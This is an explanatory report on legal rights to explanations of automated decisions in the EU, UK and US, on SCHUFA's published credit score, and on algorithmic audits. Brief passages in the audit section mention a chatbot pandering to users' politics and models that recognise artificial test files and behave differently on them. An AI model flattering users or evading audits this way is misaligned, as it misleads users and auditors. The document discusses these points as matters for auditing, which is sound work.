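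A new German rule on credit scoring took effect on 20 November 2026. According to ZDFheute's *BGH prüft Auskunftsanspruch*, credit bureaus must now disclose, on request, every score they calculated for a person in the past 12 months, the data they used, and the criteria that influenced the score most. Reuters reports that people don't have to show they were refused a contract first, but Hubrig says the rule keeps the GDPR's requirement that the score be decisive. Both could be partly right if bureaus must give this basic information to anyone who asks, but must explain how they weighed the criteria only after a score has decided something. The courts will probably have to settle the question.

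Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, criticized a draft of the rule for other reasons. It said the draft still failed to create legal certainty and objected to the absolute ban on using address data.

### Credit applications and high-risk AI

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive entitles credit applicants to an explanation in more cases than the GDPR does. Article 18(8), which EU countries have had to apply since 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment by a lender that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer signs off on the decision. The applicant can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision.

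This avoids much of the argument about who made the decision. It also puts the duty on the lender. Lenders may not know how a credit bureau calculated a score, so they will need better information from the bureaus they use. K can't use the directive against the logistics company, and probably can't use it against the phone company unless the contract included credit, for instance for a handset.

Article 86 of the AI Act is closer to what K needs for the job application. It covers decisions an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, including those for recruitment and promotion. If such a decision has legal effects on a person or affects them to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of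 the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

This right still applies when a recruiter is involved, as long as the recruiter based the decision on the model's output. But the "main elements" in Article 86 may require less detail than the GDPR does. The employer might comply by telling K that the model's score led to the rejection and that limited warehouse experience was the main reason, without saying how much experience would have been enough.

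K may also have to wait until December 2027 to use Article 86, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, which suggests that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. K could try to use it now, but shouldn't count on a court accepting it.

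The Omnibus on AI did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate bill on data law that would reword the article, making it easier for companies to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. The bill would also let companies refuse access requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection, which could affect someone who wants the data for an employment dispute. The German court was still applying the existing law in October 2026.

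### The United Kingdom

The UK has already loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally automate significant decisions about people if they provide safeguards. They must give the person information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. The older, stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

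The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. An organisation judging this must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling. If K had applied in Britain and a recruiter had approved the software's rejections 200 at a time, K could argue that the recruiter's involvement wasn't meaningful. The tests from the previous section would then be useful evidence. A company whose recruiters caught 54 of 60 planted errors would have a much better defence than one that could show only that its recruiters had clicked a button.

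If the agency were a British intelligence service, J might have an unusual right to ask for the reasoning behind its data processing. The Data Protection Act 2018 gives people this right when such a service has applied the results of the processing to them, subject to an exemption for national security.

### American notices

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but it has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application has 30 days to state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted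 against the applicant.

A notice might therefore list "length of employment" and "number of recent credit applications". This is easy to read, and it applies whether a person or a model refused the loan. But someone who has been in a job for eight months can't tell whether a year would be enough, or whether the lender thinks eight months is too long. A European explanation that included a counterfactual would be more useful, though the applicant might not be able to get one.

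Employees have a different right under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Before an employer rejects or dismisses someone because of a background report from an outside agency, it must give that person a copy of the report and a summary of their rights. The person therefore sees the report before the harm, as J needs to, and can dispute any errors. But the employer doesn't have to say which part of the report concerned it. The Act also doesn't generally cover a score that an employer calculates from its own records, so it would not help an employee in J's position.

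### Houston's teachers and Eric Loomis

Public employees can sometimes rely on the US Constitution, which forbids the government from taking someone's liberty or property without due process. A job can count as property for a teacher with a protected contract.

Houston's school district rated its teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with a prediction. SAS, a private company, calculated the scores with software it treated as a trade secret. The district wanted to fire teachers with poor ratings, but neither it nor the teachers could check the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial. It noted that mistakes in the data or code could make a score wrong, and that the teachers had no meaningful way to find them. It rejected their other constitutional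 claims.

The teachers did not win a right to see the software. The court thought the proper remedy would be to stop using secret scores for such decisions and keep the trade secrets protected. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify. A public body that can't explain its vendor's model may therefore have to do without it, at least for dismissals. But the case never reached trial, and other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

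A year earlier, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had been less demanding in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge who had seen Eric Loomis's COMPAS scores sentenced him to six years in prison, and Loomis objected that he couldn't examine how the company calculated them. The court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and the public records used in the score, and because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court did require future reports to include a warning to judges that the method is secret, that some studies had raised concerns about how it classifies minority offenders, and that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population.

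The two rulings can be partly reconciled, because the score mattered more in the Houston decisions and the teachers could check less. But a weakness in the Wisconsin court's reasoning is that checking the inputs can reveal a clerk's typing mistake but not an error in the calculation. If a program added 3 and 4 and got 9, J would notice because J has the table, while Loomis would have had no way to notice.

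The written warnings may not make up for this. They are the same for every case, unlike the specific warnings in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's last experiment, so they tell a judge to be careful without showing where a particular score might be wrong.

### Colorado and California

American states have started to fill the gap for private employers. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, covered systems that were a substantial factor in a decision about employment, credit or housing, even if a person made the final choice. After an unfavourable decision, the organisation would have had to give its main reasons, explain how and how much the system contributed, and identify the kinds and sources of data used. The person could have corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review where feasible. For K, this would have been better than most European law, because it covered a wide range of decisions and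 specified what the organisation had to disclose.

Colorado's legislators then postponed the duties from February to 30 June 2026 and worked on a narrower replacement. An employer there should check the current statute rather than rely on the 2024 text.

California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that discrimination law applies to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years, but they don't entitle a rejected applicant to an explanation. The state's privacy regulations do, though businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will have to give notice before using the technology for a significant decision and, on request, explain the logic behind a person's result and how they used that result, though they may leave out trade secrets. In many cases people can also opt out, but an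 employer doesn't have to allow this if it offers an appeal to a human with authority to change the decision.

These privacy rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. To fall outside them, a business needs someone who knows how to interpret the output, also considers other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. J's reviewer would meet that standard with the fuller screen and enough time, but probably not with the bare screen.

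### The entitlements compared

| Law | Trigger | What the person can get | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Solely automated decision with a significant effect, including a score that another company draws strongly on | Which data the organisation used, and the procedure and principles it actually applied | Complaint to the data protection authority, court order, compensation; often human review |
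| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessment involving automated processing | Explanation of the assessment, its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision | Chance to comment; review of the assessment and decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on output from a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Complaint to the authority that supervises the system |
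| UK law as amended in 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision; its logic on request | Human intervention, challenge, complaint, court |
| US credit law | Refused credit, whoever decided | Specific main reasons | Complaint to a regulator or lawsuit |
| US background report law | Employer plans to act on an outside report | Copy of the report, before the decision | Dispute with the reporting agency; lawsuit against the employer |
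| US due process, as applied in Houston | Government takes away a protected job | A meaningful chance to check the score | Court order against using it |
| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision | The logic behind the result and how the business used it | Complaint to the state; sometimes an appeal or opt-out |

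K would have the strongest right to an explanation under the GDPR, because no human read the job application and the phone company's refusal came soon after the credit check. In an American state without such a law, K would usually have no right to an explanation of the same decisions.

### Whether explanation methods can meet these duties

An organisation that uses an interpretable model can satisfy most of these laws by explaining the model's calculation to the person in plain words. If the model is opaque, the organisation has to choose a method for explaining the decision, and no law in the table specifies one.

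Counterfactual explanations fit the Dun & Bradstreet ruling best, since the Court suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result. But a single counterfactual may leave out most of the data the model used, so it doesn't fully describe which data the organisation used and how.

American lenders need to give rejected applicants a short list of reasons, which feature attribution methods can supply. But Krishna and colleagues found that these methods often disagree, including on credit data. For example, SHAP might rank missed payments, recent applications, job tenure and account age as the top four reasons, while LIME replaces account age with the applicant's total debt. The lender has to know that the factors it names mattered to the decision. To check, it could rerun the application with each factor set to an acceptable value and drop any that makes no difference. It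 would also need to change factors together, because two of them may matter only in combination.

Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role in the whole procedure, which neither method can provide. Attributions can show that experience lowered K's score by 8 points, but the employer must also find out from its own records whether the recruiter read the application, what else the recruiter considered, and how often recruiters depart from the score.

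*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compares explanation methods with the requirements of several areas of European law. It concludes that each area requires explanations with different properties, and that existing methods don't fully provide them. The main shortcomings are in correctness and in reliable estimates of how confident one can be in an explanation. Explanation cards could supply some of this information. For K, a card could include the condition that the advice to wait a year before reapplying is valid only if K takes on no new debt.

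## Writing an explanation the affected person can use

A letter can meet most of these legal duties and still leave its reader no better off. J wants to understand why the system raised a flag, find out whether anything behind it is wrong, and get it lifted. Each of these takes different information:

| J wants to | The notice has to give | In J's case |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the outcome | The reasons that decided the case | Debt (3) and records access (4) took the total past the threshold of 6 |
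| Find an error | Every fact the system used, with its source and date | An access log for 11 and 12 May, compared with a list of duties dated 8 January |
| Change the result | A change that J can make and that would be enough | Without the debt, J would score 4 |

J also has to be able to reach someone with the power to reverse the decision, or the rest is of little use.

An explanation can supply one of these without the others, and its writer can easily miss the gap. "Unresolved debt: 3 points" fully explains part of the total, but if J has had two loans, J can't tell which one the agency means. A complete copy of J's file would let J check every entry, but J couldn't tell which two of the several hundred had counted.

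### Recourse

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to get a different decision from a model by changing inputs that they can act on. Finding it is like finding a counterfactual explanation, with one restriction added:

min cost(a), such that f(x + a) is the decision the person wants and a is in A(x)

Here x is the person's file, a is a set of changes to it, and A(x) contains only the changes this person could make. If nothing in A(x) would change the decision, the person has no recourse, however many counterfactuals there are. Ustun and colleagues also wrote a program that checks how many people in a population have recourse under a linear model.

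J's agency could run that check by hand. Suppose debt is the only entry that employees can still change, because the others concern things they have already done. Paying off the debt would remove the flag in six of the 20 combinations of entries that trigger one, including J's. An employee flagged for undisclosed travel and records access can remove the flag only by showing that an entry is wrong. That may be acceptable, since an agency can have good reasons to hold past conduct against someone, but the agency shouldn't send that employee advice on improving the score.

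Correcting a false record is also a form of recourse, and may be the more important one for J. Both entries are worth disputing, even though J may feel that only the records access is unfair, because removing either would bring J below 6.

A counterfactual can be true but useless. A lender could truthfully tell a 60-year-old that she would have got the loan at 45. The restriction to A(x) rules that out, but it doesn't account for later changes to the threshold. Suppose J pays off the debt by September, but the agency has since lowered its threshold from 6 to 4. J now scores 4 and is still flagged, despite following advice that was correct in May. The agency could promise to apply the old threshold to J until a stated date. If it lowered the threshold because the old one missed too many real cases, it may not want to make that promise. In that case, it should warn J that the advice may expire.

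### J's two notices

The agency could send J this:

> An automated assessment has identified indicators relevant to your continued access to classified information. The principal factors were financial considerations and use of information systems. The assessment follows approved procedures. You may send written comments to the Personnel Security Office, which will consider your case in accordance with policy.

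This explanation would satisfy a rule that requires only notice, the main factors and a chance to comment. J would probably guess that "financial considerations" meant the debt, and might spend a week collecting bank statements. "Use of information systems" could mean anything from a weak password to espionage. J would have no reason to mention covering for a sick colleague, so the reviewer would get a long reply about the wrong entry.

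A usable notice is longer, but it still fits on a page:

> On 18 May our scoring system flagged your file for review. Your access has not changed and will not change before we have considered your reply. About nine in ten flags are false alarms. Two entries caused the flag: an unresolved debt of €9,400 (credit register, 3 March), which added 3 points, and your opening 14 files on 11 and 12 May that were outside your list of duties dated 8 January, which added 4. The log does not show whether you had permission to open the files. Your total is 7, and we review every file that scores 6 or more. Neither entry alone would have caused a flag, so please check both. If you have paid or disputed the debt, please send us the receipt or your letter. If your duties had changed, or someone asked you to open the files, please give us the name of the person who changed them or asked you. You don't need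 a document for this. If both entries are correct, paying the debt by 31 August will lower your score to 4, and we will use the present table and threshold until then. The reviewer may still ask you about the files. The attached page gives our reasons for counting these entries and the evidence for them. M. Weber (extension 4417) is reviewing your file and can close it. Please reply by 11 June. If you disagree with the result, R. Lang, who has had no part in the review, can reverse it.

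The explanation includes the date of the list of duties and the remark about permission to prompt J for facts that the agency's records lack. It says that paying the debt will lower the score, but not that it will close the case, because a reviewer who has seen 14 unexplained file openings may reasonably want an answer about them.

If J's reply shows that the list is wrong, the agency has to correct the list as well as close the case. Otherwise the table will flag J again the next time a colleague is ill. Nobody using the first version could pass the agency's test with mock notices, because that version has no entries to check.

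### SCHUFA publishes its points

J's notice covers a table with five entries. SCHUFA has taken a similar approach with most of Germany's adult population. On 17 March 2026 it introduced a score whose criteria and points anyone can look up. SCHUFA calls it "the world's first completely transparent score for creditworthiness checks". According to Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, the score uses twelve criteria in place of about 250 data points. It replaces six industry-specific scores and the base score that SCHUFA had shown consumers since 2008. Consumers can now see the same score as companies, free of charge.

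mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists the twelve criteria:

| Criterion | Most points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Payment disruptions | 264 | None on record |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 117 | None |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 99 | None or one |
| Time at current address | 94 | 20 years |
| Age of oldest credit card | 81 | 15 years |
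| Age of oldest bank contract | 69 | 20 years |
| New instalment loans, past 12 months | 66 | None |
| Longest time left on an instalment loan | 61 | No loan, or a short one |
| Property loan | 55 | Having one |
| Identity check | 38 | Completed |
| Newest credit line | 36 | None, or at least two years old |
| Instalment loan record | 19 | A loan repaid properly |

A total of 776 or more counts as excellent, 709 to 775 as good, 642 to 708 as acceptable, and 100 to 641 as sufficient. About 62% of people are in the top band.

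Published descriptions of the score disagree. Huertas gives the scale as 0 to 999 and lists the consumer's age as a criterion. SCHUFA's own page gives 100 to 999, which fits the points, because everyone who gets a score receives at least 100 for payment history. The maximum points for the twelve criteria add up to 999, which leaves no points for age, and Biallo (2026) reports that SCHUFA says age, origin, sex and name do not affect the score.

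Age still affects the score indirectly. Time at an address and the ages of the oldest credit card and oldest bank contract are together worth up to 244 points, and a 22-year-old can't have had a credit card for 15 years. They can't follow advice to get an older credit card. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kreditverträge* reports that, according to a consumer advice centre, the complaint that the score disadvantages younger people is only partly true.

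People can use the published points to work out some consequences in advance. SCHUFA gives 63 points for ten years at the same address and none for the first seven months at a new one. Someone with 720 points and no missed payments who moves after ten years therefore drops to 657, and their rating falls from good to acceptable.

Missed payments lower a score much more. SCHUFA calculates no score while a payment disruption is open. Once the person has paid, the criterion gives 100 points, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two, and SCHUFA deletes the entry after three. Somebody who would otherwise have 800 points would start again at 636, in the lowest band that gets a score. But a company can report an unpaid bill only if, among other conditions, it has sent at least two written reminders and the customer has not disputed the claim. So the most useful thing K could learn from SCHUFA's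 page is to dispute a wrong bill straight away.

Other advice would be accurate but unwise to follow. A property loan adds 55 points, but it wouldn't make sense for K to buy a flat just to get a phone contract. Opening a first credit card starts the period that one criterion measures, but it loses points on another because the card counts as a recent contract.

The reform also shows how quickly advice can go out of date. SCHUFA says that inquiries made up 40% of its previous bank score and make up around 20% of the new one (216 of 999 points, from the table). For someone who had spent 2025 avoiding inquiries, that effort counted about half as much under the new score as it would have under the old one.

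### The complaints

SCHUFA says 83% of consumers stayed in the same band, 9% moved up and 8% moved down, most often from excellent to good. It holds data on 68 million people, so 8% is around five million. Some of them went to Germany's consumer advice centres. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the centres' federation, vzbv, analyses cases from March to May. The centres select striking cases, so vzbv can't say how common the problems are. But the report shows what people can still lack when a company has published every point.

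Many people wanted to know why their score had got worse when nothing in their lives had changed. One man complained that the old system had upgraded him the day before the new one sharply downgraded him. The points table shows how someone gets to 695 now, but to see what has changed they would also need the old calculation, which SCHUFA never published in this form. An organisation that replaces an opaque model with a readable one should expect this question, and could prepare a short comparison for each person it downgrades.

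Others could see the rule and didn't accept it. A man with more than €300,000 in readily available money and no debts had a score of 695, which is only "acceptable", because none of the twelve criteria measures savings. Another asked what his flat had to do with his finances. SCHUFA answers that, statistically, people who have recently moved are more likely to get into payment difficulties. Selbst and Barocas warned that people judge a disclosed rule by intuition, which fails here. The rule may well be accurate, but SCHUFA's page on the criterion gives no figures, so readers have to rely on its claim.

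Finding and correcting errors was harder than reading the table. SCHUFA had the wrong starting date for one man's address and would correct it only if he paid for an official certificate of residence. He also couldn't find out where the date had come from. Another person wrote in early April to ask for information and a correction, and had heard nothing by 3 May. A third asked SCHUFA to check his score, and it told him only that the score was correct and could not be changed. In *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring*, vzbv asks that credit bureaus be required to tell people when a company reports a payment disruption, and to employ enough staff to deal with inquiries. With 164 points at stake, telling people about these reports would probably help them more than another page about the criteria.

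Being able to change the result is less valuable when it means keeping an expensive bank account. People complained that switching to a cheaper bank or phone company lowered their score. SCHUFA has reduced this effect by counting several inquiries within 28 days as one. But some consumers told the advice centres that they now felt forced to plan their contracts around the score, and they can't control how often companies make inquiries about them.

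### Scores that the app leaves out

Even someone who understands all twelve criteria may not know why a bank refused them. Only about a quarter of the companies that used the industry scores had switched to the new one by March 2026, according to Huertas, and the old scores remain available until the end of 2028. K's phone company might still use an old score.

In September, Hampel and Heck reported in *Mehr Transparenz beim Schufa-Score?*, for the Süddeutsche Zeitung, that SCHUFA had given a false impression of having only one score for consumers. Its press release in the spring had opened with "ein Score" (one score). *Bericht*, a news summary of the investigation, says that SCHUFA has offered banks a separate mortgage score since summer 2025, which consumers cannot see in the app. Companies request it only about 300 times a week, compared with about 300,000 times for the new score, but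 a mortgage is the largest loan most people ever take out.

SCHUFA replied that it had never promised a single score. According to dpa-AFX's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz*, the company said it would publish the criteria for the mortgage score once that score becomes relevant to consumers. It expects the new score to make up a good 80% of its credit scores by the end of 2028. It also confirmed that a few large customers buy summaries, such as the total of a person's loans and leases, for their own risk models.

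This last practice could undo some of the reform's benefit. Huertas points out that a score with so few criteria may be less precise, and that lenders may need extra data or models of their own. (SCHUFA says its customers' tests confirmed that the new score predicts well.) If lenders add such models, the opaque part of the calculation will move from the credit bureau to the bank.

SCHUFA can correct K's data, but its 2023 privacy notice refers people to the company that requested the score for questions about how it was used. A useful refusal letter from the phone company would therefore give K the score, name the bureau that supplied it, list anything else the company considered, and identify an employee who can change the decision.

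### Explanations that discourage appeals

Explanations can also make people feel more fairly treated. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a 2026 study in which researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with the help of AI. One group got a general explanation of how the AI worked, another got a specific explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with the general one and 4.33 with the specific one.

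The small difference between the last two figures is worrying, because a general description of how an AI works put people off appealing almost as much as an account of the recommendation itself, yet it gives nobody a way to judge whether their own ruling was right. The researchers found that feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Not feeling respected may also be part of what went wrong at SCHUFA, where people had the whole points table but some got a stock reply to their own question, or none.

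These were intentions in an imagined case, and people who had really lost might behave differently. The reported results also don't separate sound rulings from unsound ones, so they can't show whether the explanations mainly discouraged appeals against sound rulings. Someone who understands a sound ruling and drops the appeal saves money and months of worry, but if the ruling is unsound, dropping the appeal leaves the mistake uncorrected.

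The total number of appeals doesn't distinguish these cases. In this invented example, the agency sends notices to 100 people with wrong flags and 100 with sound ones:

| Notice | Wrong flags contested | Sound flags contested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Entries, sources and dates | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Reassuring account of the system | 15 | 45 | 60 |

Both explanations cut appeals by 40%, so a manager who counted only appeals would think them equally good. But most of the people who stop appealing after the first explanation have no grounds for an appeal, while the second leads 35 people to accept a wrong flag they would otherwise have contested.

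The agency can test for this by putting a false entry in half of its mock notices and comparing how many people contest each kind. A second reviewer could also recheck a random sample of real flags that nobody contested. If mistakes are as common in that sample as among the contested flags, the notice isn't helping employees find errors, even if they say in surveys that the process was fair.

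## What an auditor needs to see

An auditor should recheck uncontested flags, because employees can see only their own notices. Even if J's notice is accurate, J can't tell from it whether the table flags some groups of staff more often than others. An auditor can find out, though explanations of individual flags won't help much. The auditor needs records about all 20,000 staff and a way to confirm that the agency uses the model it handed over.

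### A gap in the flags

Suppose 4,000 of the agency's staff were born abroad, and that the table flags people at these rates:

| | Staff | Flags in a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | 4,000 | 90 | 2.25% |
| Others | 16,000 | 210 | 1.31% |

The first rate is 1.71 times the second. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor calculates the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

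√(1/90 − 1/4,000 + 1/210 − 1/16,000) ≈ 0.125

Dividing and multiplying 1.71 by e^(1.96 × 0.125), or about 1.28, gives a 95% interval of about 1.34 to 2.19. The whole interval lies above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The agency could make the same figures look much better by comparing the staff who were not flagged. American employers often use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb based on the ratio between the rates at which two groups get the favourable outcome. A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Here the favourable outcome is not being flagged, and the rates are 97.75% for staff born abroad and 98.69% for other staff. The ratio is 0.99, which looks almost even. When an outcome is rare, an auditor should calculate one ratio for the people who get it and another for the people who don't.

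### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio doesn't show whether the flags were right. Of the table's 300 flags, 26 are real cases. If 8 of those are among the 90 flags for people born abroad and 18 are among the other 210, about 9% of the flags are right in both groups. If the split is 3 and 23, the shares are 3% and 11%, and the table is flagging people born abroad on weaker evidence. The auditor needs the result of every investigation to know which split is the real one, preferably over several years, because even a split of 3 and 23 would be only just distinguishable from chance.

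The ratio also doesn't show which entry causes the gap. The auditor can test this by deleting one entry from everybody's file and recalculating the table. Suppose that without undisclosed foreign travel, the algorithm flags 40 people born abroad and 160 others, which is 1% of each group. Travel would then account for the gap, but the reason could be innocent or troubling. Staff born abroad may visit family more often and so forget to report more trips. Or the agency may check border records mainly for people it already distrusts. The auditor therefore needs the entries for all staff, flagged or not, and a note of how the agency discovered each one.

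Reviewers' decisions on flagged staff can widen the gap or nearly close it. If reviewers open a case on 60% of flagged staff born abroad and 40% of other flagged staff, people born abroad are 2.6 times as likely to face a case. If those percentages are swapped, the ratio is only 1.14. To see how reviewers affect the gap, the auditor needs a log of each reviewer's decisions, with the reason for each, the time it took and what was on the screen.

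The log also has to preserve the entries and the version of the table from the day of the flag. But Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) point out in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* that a record can be complete and unaltered and still describe a wrong answer. A perfect log of J's flag, for example, would include an out-of-date list of duties.

### Levels of access

An organisation can give an auditor several kinds of access, and each leaves something open:

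| Access | What the auditor can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether flag rates differ between groups | Why they differ |
| Queries | Whether changing an entry on a file changes the result | How the model treats files that the auditor didn't think to try |
| Model internals | How the model calculates a score, as far as a person can follow it | Why the developers built it that way |
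| Training data and documentation | Which past cases it learned from, and which choices the developers made | How the finished model behaves |
| Decision logs | What happened to each person, from the first entry to the final decision | Whether the recorded facts were true |

Training data can't replace access to the model, because developers can train very different models on the same data. But documents can reveal priorities that nobody would think to test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the example of Facebook's News Feed algorithm, which once gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes". Facebook's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the weights early on could have asked the company to justify them.

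### Whether queries are enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than send a model inputs and read its outputs. Their main reason is that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so tests can reveal faults but can't show that none remain. Developers who know the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

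Access to a model's internals can provide stronger evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to collect conversations and look for pandering, but one with access to its internals can also test whether its internal activity differs between conservative and liberal users. If it doesn't, the chatbot probably can't adjust its answers to suit a user's politics. They admit that methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect.

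How much this matters depends on the model. An auditor can try all 32 combinations of entries in J's table, but not every combination of inputs to a model with 200 of them. An agency that chooses a readable model therefore also makes its audits much easier and more conclusive.

Cen and Alur are more cautious about deeper access, because auditors have limited budgets and can use the same set of queries to test many different models, even after a developer has redesigned one. Queries also don't expose a company's weights or data, whereas broad access could reduce its competitive advantage or show attackers where the system is weak. Cen and Alur consider queries the minimum and want auditors to justify any further access by what they are trying to establish. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal developers' intentions or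 whether they followed good practice.

They claim that the results of querying an AI system are guaranteed to match how it behaves in practice, which seems too strong. The results may not match if the company gives the auditor a different model, or if the model can recognise artificial files, as the ones Slack and colleagues built could. The auditor should mix real files into the queries and compare the answers with the scores in the log.

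Casper and colleagues propose reducing the risk of leaks with methods from other industries. An auditor could run tests on the developer's servers without being able to copy the model, or work in a secure room on site, as international nuclear inspectors do. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules could work as they do in financial auditing. These methods address secrecy better than cost, because site visits are expensive and nobody has yet worked out how to make remote access both flexible and secure. Secrecy is a weak objection for J's agency, which already trusts 20,000 people with secret material and could vet an auditor in the same way.

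Whoever commissions the audit also has to decide in advance who must prove what. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical test, with the starting assumption working like a legal presumption. Suppose a group of 200 staff has 4 flags and the other 19,800 staff have 296. The group's flag rate is 1.34 times that of the other staff, with a confidence interval of about 0.50 to 3.55. On these records, the agency passes if the auditor has to prove that the table treats the group worse, but fails if the agency has to prove that the ratio is below 1.25.

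### Flattering explanations

An organisation that doesn't want to give an auditor access might offer an explanation instead. Suppose J's agency has bought the vendor's opaque model, which also flags 90 staff born abroad and 210 others. The vendor keeps the model secret but supplies a simple points table that imitates it:

| | Flags, born abroad | Flags, others | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
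| The model | 90 | 210 | 1.71 |
| The imitation | 60 | 240 | 1.00 |

If the imitation flags 60 of the same 90 people, and the same 210 people plus 30 more, it disagrees with the model about only 60 of the 20,000 staff. The vendor can truthfully advertise 99.7% agreement, and an auditor who studies only the imitation will miss the whole gap. (With flags this rare, an imitation that flagged nobody would agree 98.5% of the time.)

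Fairwashing is using a carefully chosen explanation to make an unfair model look fair. Casper and colleagues warn that people can exploit explanation methods to justify harmful decisions. A vendor can do this without tampering with the model. It could make 50 imitations that all agree closely with the model and give the auditor the one that looks fairest.

The simplest protection is to calculate group rates from the model's flags, never the imitation's. The auditor should also measure agreement separately for the flagged people in each group. Here the imitation reproduces all 210 flags in the larger group but only two thirds of the 90 in the smaller one. The auditor could then read the 60 files on which the model and the imitation disagree, and would find that everyone flagged only by the model was born abroad.

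Asking how many imitations the vendor tried and how it picked this one would also help. An auditor who can query the model doesn't have to rely on the vendor's answer. They can build a separate imitation, or change the suspicious entries on real files and see which flags disappear.

### New York's published audits

*Local Law 144 of 2021*, in effect in New York City since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The audit requires little more than the tool's outputs. The employer hires the auditor, publishes a summary of the results and tells candidates about the tool.

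The auditor has to report how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race and each combination of the two, or how highly it scores them. An impact ratio then compares each group with the most favoured one. The data normally come from the tool's past use. If there are too few records, the auditor may use test data but must explain how they were produced. Cen and Alur note that the rules require statistically significant results without saying how to judge significance. The rules also leave unclear whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring decision.

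These audits therefore report a figure equivalent to the agency's 1.71. The auditor doesn't have to check whether high scorers do the job better, which input causes a gap, or what recruiters did with the scores. The law also sets no limit on how large a gap may be.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for these audits in autumn 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. Most of the employers came from a list of those that hire Cornell graduates, so the results might differ for other kinds of work.

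The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges this for itself, so two companies could use identical software and only one might need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or has no such tool.

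The published results look better than what auditors describe. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold an audit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit over a published ratio could cost much more. The audits also left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of those ratios concerned indigenous groups.

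More audits have appeared since. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024. But publishing the reports helps only if someone checks them competently. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review of the city's enforcement. The responsible city agency had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

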